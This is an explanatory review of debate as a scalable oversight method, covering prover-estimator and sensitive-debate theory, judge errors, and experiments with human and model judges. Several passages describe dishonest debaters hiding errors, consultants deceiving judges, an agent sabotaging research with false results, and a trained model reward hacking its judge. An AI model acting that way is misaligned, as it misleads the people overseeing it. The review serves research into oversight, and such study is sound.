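Prover-estimator debate is designed to keep the shortcut. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find an error.

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
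2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
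5. At the last subclaim, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Alice also earns points at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's probability, and the possible gains and losses grow each round.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by dividing it into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each has a 90 percent chance of being true but that exactly one is false, so the original claim must be false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 points if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. She gains nothing on average, so hiding the error from Bob no longer helps her unless she knows more than he does about where it is.

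In general, Bob finds suitable probabilities by repeatedly practicing against Alice and correcting the errors she exploits. The proof shows that this takes at most a limited multiple of her computation, but that multiple includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For the ten subclaims above, this factor is about a billion, so the method is practical only if Alice divides claims into very few parts.

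An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that could come up, and her argument must be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion of an argument with stability ρ has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 do, one wrong study is enough, so ρ is 50.

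Without stability, Bob can defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its parts. The protocol then rejects true claims as well as false ones, so it loses usefulness but not safety. Stability is hard to define correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined it differently, and three of its authors later found an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

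The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, and only if Bob has adapted to her particular strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), written by the same three researchers and one other, removes both limitations. In its protocol, Alice again divides her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

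In the example of the studies, if Alice says that two-thirds support the drug when no majority does, she must be lying about at least a quarter of those she counts as supporting it. Bob therefore has at least a 25 percent chance of catching a lie by picking one of those at random. In a debate with d levels, his chance is at least 1/ρᵈ. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does.

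How much this saves depends on the shape of the argument. Three levels of majorities over 99 studies each make about 970,000 items at the bottom, but Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so 300 repetitions would expose Alice about 99 percent of the time. With the million transactions, both halves have to be right at every level, so ρ is 2, and over 20 levels Bob's guaranteed chance falls to one in a million. Unless he can work out where the error is, he might as well check every transaction, and the protocol offers no saving on the kind of calculation that debate seemed to shorten so well.

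Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, so further progress will require some additional knowledge of how people judge. Barnes and Christiano had suggested in 2020 that robust arguments might be safe to trust. Li and colleagues prove this and provide a measure of robustness.

### When the judge is wrong

All these protocols use human judgment as the standard of correctness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows for disagreement between people, but leaves open what happens if people are wrong about some questions.

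Narrowing a debate to one step can let a judge's rare mistake decide the outcome. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one correct step in 1,000. A correct argument of a million steps then contains about 1,000 steps that the judge would reject, and a dishonest Bob needs to know only one of them to win, because he chooses which half to pursue. A dishonest Alice can likewise put her error where she expects the judge to miss it. If a program chose the step at random, the judge would reject a correct argument in only one debate in 1,000, but a single real error would come up in only one debate in a million.

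Debate theory usually handles this with an assumption, which *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* formulates as a requirement that the full procedure, with every human judgment it calls for, must already give a safe answer. Debate then only reduces the work needed to carry out that procedure. If people's answers vary at random, the procedure can correct for this by including enough of them. It must also be robust to systematic errors, which repeating the same questions won't remove.

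Irving and colleagues suggested replacing the single judge with a majority vote of several. As with votes among debating models, this helps only if the judges' mistakes are largely independent. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best jury of three scored 89.61 percent, 0.06 points more than the best single judge, because the best judges made mostly the same mistakes.

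Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call the deliberate use of such weaknesses "judge hacking" in the title of a paper on recursive debate, which repeatedly divides a claim into parts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. They also cite the judge hacking paper on both the benefits and the vulnerabilities of juries. A debater who knows what most jurors get wrong can win over the whole jury at once.

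Zhang and colleagues account for the judge's mistakes mathematically. They treat a person questioning a single model, with no opposing debater, as an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover's claims. The person makes a series of small checks, rejecting the claim if one fails and accepting it after enough have passed. The proof limits both the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one.

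The two limits conflict because each added check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted but gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose each check, done properly, exposes a false claim at least half the time, and the person makes a mistake in 2 percent of checks. After five checks, a false claim has at most about a 4 percent chance of being accepted, and a true claim that the model defends adequately has at least a 90 percent chance. After ten checks, those figures fall to about 0.1 percent and 82 percent.

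These limits hold whatever strategy the model uses, and the person can choose questions as the conversation develops. But applying the limits requires knowing how often a check misses a false claim and how often people carry it out wrongly. If a conference schedule violates any of its J requirements, checking one at random exposes a violation with a probability of at least 1/J. There is no comparable figure for checking whether a study is flawed or a policy is wise.

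*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also uses one prover instead of two debaters, but it treats human judgments as correct by definition, as the debate protocols do.

### What else a safety case needs

Even a protocol that handled all these problems would be only part of the reason to trust a system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl and co-authors (2025) sketch one based on debate for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Besides a protocol in which good play implies honesty, they need evidence that training has made the agent good at the game and hasn't left winning strategies unexplored. The agent must also stay honest after deployment, so they propose to keep training it while it works. The setting must tolerate some errors, because the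 guarantees allow a small share of wrong answers. That excludes tasks in which one bad action would be catastrophic.

The requirement that training succeed is already hard to meet. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator, on questions about long reading passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, and they didn't become more truthful. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't reliably turn into behavior that models can learn, and they argue that small size alone doesn't explain the failure. But models this small are a poor test of that argument, because the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability before any training.

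## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The theory does not establish whether debate helps real judges. From 2022 to 2024, researchers mostly tested this with questions about a long story that the debaters had read and the judge had not.

The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension dataset. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, says that each text takes 20 to 45 minutes to read and that skimming or searching for keywords isn't enough to answer the questions. Most of the texts were old science fiction stories, so general knowledge was little help. The researchers kept two options per question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

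### Short debates that didn't help

The design began with *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), in which 14 hired writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about a story. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts. The judges were online workers, who could see the story but had only 90 seconds to look at it and the arguments before choosing an answer.

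About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, workers who saw only the story were right 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for those who also saw the excerpts and 71.7 percent for those who saw both the excerpts and the arguments. Workers who saw the excerpts without the arguments also did best on the other questions. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments because they found them misleading.

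The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the false claims. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a rebuttal to each argument and gave judges five minutes. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship with human passengers. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased. The rebuttal to the wrong answer included the correct objection that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

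Such rebuttals made no measurable difference overall. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8 percent when they also had the arguments, and 72.2 percent when they had the rebuttals as well.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* offers several explanations. The judges could skim the story, and may have learned as much that way as from the arguments. They couldn't question the writers. The exchange always stopped after one rebuttal, so a writer could lie in that rebuttal without anyone answering. That study changed all of these conditions at once, so its better results don't show which mattered most.

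### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judge now saw nothing of the story except what the debaters quoted. Each turn could contain 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either asked for another round or stopped. The judge's score was

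log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term rewards judges for stating their real confidence. The second discourages them from waiting while the debaters quote the story piece by piece.

Judges were right in 84 percent of the 154 debates and 74 percent of the 96 consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0. Under the scoring rule, which penalized extra rounds, judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who said 50–50 and stopped immediately would have scored −1, so on average judges would have scored better without hearing from the consultant at all.

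Judges made about 25 mistakes in each format. In 52 percent of those in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. Debate largely removes this problem, because the opponent can produce the missing passage. In 46 percent of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had overlooked a strong argument or piece of evidence, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer the opening claims. (A mistake could have several causes.)

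Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to help the judge, because the honest side will miss less, and better consultants to do more harm, because they will hide more. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too. Obfuscated arguments, which had been a problem for Barnes and Christiano, were not a significant problem in this study, perhaps because a dispute about a story usually depends on a passage that someone can quote.

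Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued in place of humans. Human judges were right in 78 percent of its debates and 80 percent of its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges of its consultancies were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than for the right one (74 percent). It also quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and it often repeated itself.

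### Making the models more persuasive

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better debates from AI models. Two copies of a model wrote their arguments simultaneously over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A consultant got 300 words, so the judge had the same amount to read in both formats.

The debaters marked their quotations, and a program looked for each one in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labeled exact matches verified and everything else unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The program can catch invented quotations, but not real ones taken out of context.

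To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several versions of each argument, usually 16 and at most 32. Another model, which like the judge couldn't read the story, compared each version with a dummy opponent that said only that its own answer was best. The version it rated most likely to win went into the debate. This method, called best-of-N sampling, doesn't require knowing the correct answers and gives the honest and dishonest debaters the same help. They also had models revise their arguments after reading critiques, which helped less.

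The table shows judge accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo was the debater and consultant and chose each argument from 16 versions. The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 21 judges and 47 questions. The first human figure comes from a separate test with 24 questions, and the last comes from an earlier test of people who had read the texts.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
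|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

For the model judge, debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between guessing and reading the story. Human judges nearly matched people who had read it. Letting them question the debaters made no difference, but their confidence helped predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts in which the judge was at least 75 percent sure, 65 percent of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94 percent of those. When judges erred in debates, the most common cause was again the honest debater, who had picked poor quotations in 67 percent of these cases.

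The most important result for training is that the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the higher-rated ones. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters.

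In consultancy, by contrast, choosing the most persuasive of many arguments helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending right answers, so selection could do more to improve their deception.

If this pattern holds in general, developers could reward models for winning debates and get more truthful verdicts without knowing the answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues later repeated the tournament with other models and tasks. Judges were again more accurate with stronger debaters when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent.

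### A judge who believed almost anyone

The model judge's low score in consultancy may be due more to the judge than to consultancy. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael objected that the judge had accepted the consultant's answer about 90 percent of the time. Since half of the consultants were defending wrong answers, the judge couldn't have been right more than about 60 percent of the time, even if every rejection was correct. The objection doesn't apply to the human judges, who scored 78 percent with a consultant and still did better with a debate.

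In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) improved the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, by training it on human verdicts from the two previous studies. Before this training, it sided with the consultant 72 percent of the time. Afterward, it sided with even the most persuasive consultants only about half of the time.

The debaters were also trained, starting from the small model Llama-3-8B. The model was first trained to imitate existing debates and then trained by debating itself. At each turn it generated two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Training favored the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

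On 433 new questions, this training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, winning 50 percent of the time instead of 36, but the judge became no more accurate. Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive consultants made their judge less accurate, but that did not happen with this less gullible judge.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98 percent of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in the first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the trained judge.

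Arnesen and colleagues then added two versions of consultancy to find out which part of a debate helps.

| Format | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Judges were 9 points more accurate with a debate than with one consultant, and 7 of those points can be gained by using two consultants who never see each other's arguments. Responding to an opponent adds at most 2 points, and part of that may come from the different training. Judges were also just as accurate after one-round debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, as after two rounds. Debate seems to have worked here mainly by showing the judge the evidence for both answers. Irving and colleagues had expected it to work because each side would expose the other's errors.

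### Finding evidence or judging arguments

The main objection to this design is that debate may have helped by retrieving the right passages, without helping the judge reason better. The judge in these experiments lacks part of a text, and every quotation supplies some of it.

Several results suggest that seeing the text helps judges more than the debaters' arguments do. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, excerpts helped and arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues had their models debate with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only, because free-form arguments made it easier to defend a wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations. In the experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, every judge model, including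 the weakest, did better by reading the text than by judging a debate about it. Bowman points out that in a long enough debate, the debaters will end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can then read it and ignore the arguments.

Having an opponent still makes retrieved text more useful to the judge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human debates revealed 3.5 percent of the story on average. Consultancies, where one side chose all the excerpts, revealed 5.8 percent but left judges less accurate. An opponent can also make a claim credible without any quotation. If a debater says that the story never mentions bounty hunters, no excerpt can prove it, but the other side would surely quote such a mention if there were one. This could be very useful to someone supervising a model that has read thousands of documents they have no time to read.

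The result is much weaker evidence about a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. A program can confirm for any judge that a sentence appears in a story, but for most arguments no program can confirm that the conclusion follows. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from the judge only in access to information, and that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They had also seen no gain from debate in early trials where nothing was hidden from the judge.

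Jiang and colleagues call hiding information from the judge a poor proxy for a gap in ability, and Elasky and colleagues distinguish retrieving evidence from checking an answer. Later experiments in mathematics, programming and logic therefore gave the judge the full problem, as did Kenton, Janzer and colleagues when they trained models with debate.

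## Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used nine sets of questions to test whether debate still helps when the judge has all the facts. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read. In five, everyone had the same information. Those five covered exam questions from MMLU, school mathematics, formal logic, questions that invite common misconceptions, and hard science questions from GPQA. The ninth set included images, which the judge could also see. Each question had two possible answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

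Judges generally did better with a debate than with a consultant, whether or not any information was hidden from them. Debate compared less favorably with having the judge answer directly. When an article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When nothing was hidden, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse after a debate than when they answered directly. Debate helped GPT-3.5 by a margin that was barely statistically significant and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to these last two judges, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. Even so, the benefit is small at best, and one narrow success among four judges could be due to chance.

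Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict either made no difference or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

They also examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument. In 6 of the 12 about misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

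### When the consultant has to defend a falsehood

Debate beats consultancy partly because a coin toss decides which answer the consultant has to defend. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84 percent of the time by itself, so a judge who always accepted its choice would have scored the same. Beating the coin-toss version of consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate is better than asking a strong model and trusting its answer.

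*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes letting the consultant choose its side and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is usually easier to defend, the consultant will learn to choose the true side, even if honesty is not one of its goals. After training, the side it chooses is the final answer.

Roger argues that a consultant rewarded for convincing the judge can even beat debate. Suppose a judge understands only Spanish, few of the texts are in Spanish, and the models don't know about the judge's limitation. In most debates, the judge can only guess. But the consultant does best by always defending the truth, because doing so is rewarded whenever the judge happens to understand the text.

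Debate researchers who replied to Roger questioned whether the truth is more convincing when a judge hears only one side. A judge might find an argument that √3 is rational just as plausible as an argument that it is irrational, and see the difference only when comparing them. The researchers also defended the coin toss for measuring how much a judge learns, since a judge gains nothing from it by trusting blindly. The coin toss suits that purpose, but a developer deciding which method to use needs the comparison with open consultancy.

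Kenton and colleagues made that comparison by sorting the exchanges they already had. For open consultancy, they kept only those in which the consultant had been assigned the answer it would have chosen. For open debate, they took ordinary debates that had already been judged, identified which debater had been assigned the answer it would have chosen, and checked how often that debater won.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall, open consultancy was at least as accurate as open debate. (An early version of the results, which the team revised in July 2024, had understated its accuracy.)

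Accuracy alone doesn't show which judge is better. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that accepts every answer is also right on 84, but it rewards 16 mistakes. A judge that accepts nine-tenths of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones is right about as often but rewards only 8 mistakes, so it is the better judge for training.

Assigning sides also requires models that can argue well for something false. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The team dropped the project mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges also see the whole problem, but they start with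 a mistaken belief.

### A critic who is free to agree

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer's solution, so nobody has to defend an assigned answer. Once the critic has taken a position, both give two rounds of speeches before the judge rules. Elasky and colleagues compare this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

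The team used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored cells before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and a grid counts as correct only if every cell is right.

Elasky and colleagues average the judge's scores on right and wrong solutions in a measure called macro-F1. They calculate each score as follows:

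F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right one it rejects, and a miss is a wrong one it approves. The score for right solutions works the same way. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves everything scores 0.86 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. A judge that approves 70 of the right solutions and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is 85 percent accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

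The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100, along with how often each model solves the problems by itself.

| Task | Debaters (solve alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 69.2 | 83.3 |
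| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | 74.1 | 73.9 |

Debate raised scores by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. Part of the gain for the larger Qwen pair came from the instructions, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and look for a failing input itself. With simpler instructions, the consultancy score rose to 77.4 and the gain fell to 7.3 points.

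In a discussion of the results, a debate researcher objected to the choice of measure because macro-F1 favors judges with more balanced verdicts. If half of the solutions are right, a judge who approves a random half scores 50, while one who approves a random 90 percent scores about 40, even though both are guessing. In response, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) calculated in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that this effect explains only about 1 of the 14 points for the larger Qwen pair. They also reported ordinary accuracy, which rose by 10.8 points for the Gemini pair, 10.9 for the Claude pair and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair.

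### Catching wrong solutions

Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. With the Gemini pair, the judge approved a wrong solution on 18.3 percent of the puzzles after consultancy and 8.3 percent after debate. The figures were 27.7 and 18.5 percent for the Claude pair, and 16.0 and 8.7 percent for the larger Qwen pair. Judges did not reject more right solutions after debate than after consultancy.

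On the logic puzzles, the proposer's explanation made the Claude judge more likely to approve both right and wrong solutions. When the judge saw only the proposed grid, it rejected a right solution on 21.0 percent of the puzzles and approved a wrong one on 16.0 percent. With the explanation, rejections of right solutions fell to 2.5 percent, but approvals of wrong ones rose to 27.7 percent. The critic's objections reversed most of that rise.

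One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. With three nodes, only two shapes are possible. If two nodes hang directly from the top one, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. If the nodes form a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. For n = 3 and s = 3, the program should therefore answer that no such tree exists.

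The proposer's program refused an input only if s was smaller than n, so it accepted n = 3 and s = 3 and printed the first tree, whose total is 5 rather than 3. When the judge had only the program, it reran the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge derived this limit itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, which neither debater had tested, and rejected the program.

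### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic is useful only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and only if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

The table shows how often the judge and the critic were wrong about a solution. The last two columns show how often the judge had done some checking of its own when its verdict was correct. Another model, Claude Opus, assessed this from the judges' written verdicts, and no person checked its labels.

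| Debaters, task | Judge's errors, solution only | Critic's errors | Judge's errors with one critique | Judge checked, solution only | Judge checked, with one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | 24% | 9% | 9% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, logic | 37% | 22% | 20% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 22% | 11% | 11% | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 17% | 20% | 18% | 67% | 16% |
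| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 25% | 24% | 23% | 61% | 25% |

In the pairs that benefited, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge did with only the solution, and the critique lowered the judge's error rate to about the critic's. The other two judges had little or nothing to gain from their critics.

Whether a debater's critiques help depends on how well it checks solutions compared with the judge. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them isn't enough, since this was true of every debater in the study, including those whose critiques didn't help. A stronger judge therefore benefits less from debate. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller judge in its own debates, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With only a consultant, it scored 80.5, slightly below the 83.3 that the smaller judge reached with a debate.

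In one debate judged by the smaller gpt-oss model, the proposer's program printed 4 for the input 0, where the correct answer was 1. The critic named that input, but the judge didn't check how the program handled it. The judge responded with a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for 0, which it didn't have, and approved the program with 99 percent confidence.

However, the evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. The two pairs that didn't benefit met neither condition, so the experiment can't show what a careless judge would do with a much better critic. Even the judges that seemed to check may have been following the critic much of the time. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when the critic was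 wrong. The problems that mislead a critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it.

If so, a developer could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. The judge is there in case the critic can't be trusted, but this experiment didn't test that case, because nobody had trained the critics to win. The debate researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected that the set-up resembles an elaborate grading procedure more than an adversarial debate.

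Critics also mistakenly objected to correct answers, in 3 to 11 percent of cases on code and less than 2 percent on the logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think the rate is higher on code because a judge that can't run a program can easily believe a false account of what it does, while a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several examples. Running the program on the critic's input would settle many of these disputes.

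### One critique is enough for a verdict

Further speeches after the critic's first statement added almost nothing. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94 to 99 percent of the problems. When the verdicts differed, neither format was consistently better. With the smallest judge, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, without improving the judge's score.

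A critic that has found a failing input can state it at once for the judge to test, while a mistaken critic may just repeat its mistake. In one debate, the critic misread a correct program because it overlooked that a counter goes down after each step. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same faulty account.

For a single verdict, one critique is therefore better value than a full debate. With the larger Qwen pair, a critique cost about 2 cents per programming problem, compared with 6 cents for a debate. Extra rounds may still be useful during training, which these experiments don't cover.

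The critic also contributes more than extra text or computing time. Adding a second consultant, with its own solution and defense, raised the larger Qwen judge's score by only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance, and lowered the smallest judge's score by 5.6 points.

### Mathematics and the limits of the evidence

The first results from this project were mostly negative. Elasky and Nakasako (2026) reported in February that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, because judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both participants were wrong. The flaws in BigCodeBench contributed to these results. On that benchmark, judges approved wrong solutions 90 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues later dropped the benchmark from the main experiments.

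In June they added three sets of competition mathematics problems, with 721 to 745 problems per pair. The table again gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

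Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes, for a total of five out of eight across code, logic and mathematics. But consultancy is a poor baseline here, because the proposer's defense misled all three judges. Of these three pairs, only the larger Qwen pair did better with debate than when the judge saw only the solution. By that stricter standard, debate clearly helped four of the eight pairs.

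The answer keys can also miss gaps in reasoning when the final answer is right. In an earlier mathematics pilot, a proposer found the right number for an inequality problem by assuming, without proof, which sequence was optimal, and the critic accepted that step. Both the solution and the critic's approval count as correct under the answer key.

Elasky and colleagues had so few pairs that they present their two conditions as a hypothesis. They recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on debate. The logic puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the programming problems, so the critic's advantage can't be cleanly separated from other differences in ability.

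In every pair, the judge and debaters also came from the same developer and usually the same model family. A judge may find it easier to follow a related model's reasoning, but the two may also overlook the same errors. Elasky and colleagues think the second effect is more likely. If they are right, a critic from another family might find mistakes that these critics missed.

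## Debate as a source of reward in training

In those tests, researchers only counted the judge's verdicts. When the verdict is used as a reward in training, the proposer and the critic each learn to get the verdict that earns them reward.

A judge can do very well in a test and still fail in training. The test measures how often the judge errs on the answers a model writes at the time. Training then makes the answers the judge approves more common, so a mistake too rare to affect the test score can end up producing most of the reward.

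In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems in 36 runs, using seven judges. The six judges they tested on the model's own answers were 93 to 99 percent accurate, averaged over right and wrong answers. Yet in 12 of the runs, the model learned to win approval with answers that contained no real mathematics. Such answers were very rare at first, so the researchers had planted examples of 14 known flaws in the model's earlier training. The experiment therefore shows which flaws a model exploits first, but not how often exploitation arises naturally.

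They predicted the first one from the number of rewards each flaw would earn per training step:

rewards = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × rate at which the judge approves them

With 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 4 percent of answers and wins the judge's approval 60 percent of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A flaw that appears in 0.3 percent of answers and wins approval 90 percent of the time is rewarded less than once per step on average. The model will exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge is more likely to approve an answer containing the rarer one. Multiplying each flaw's frequency by its approval rate correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit first in all 12 runs, while the approval rate alone did so in six.

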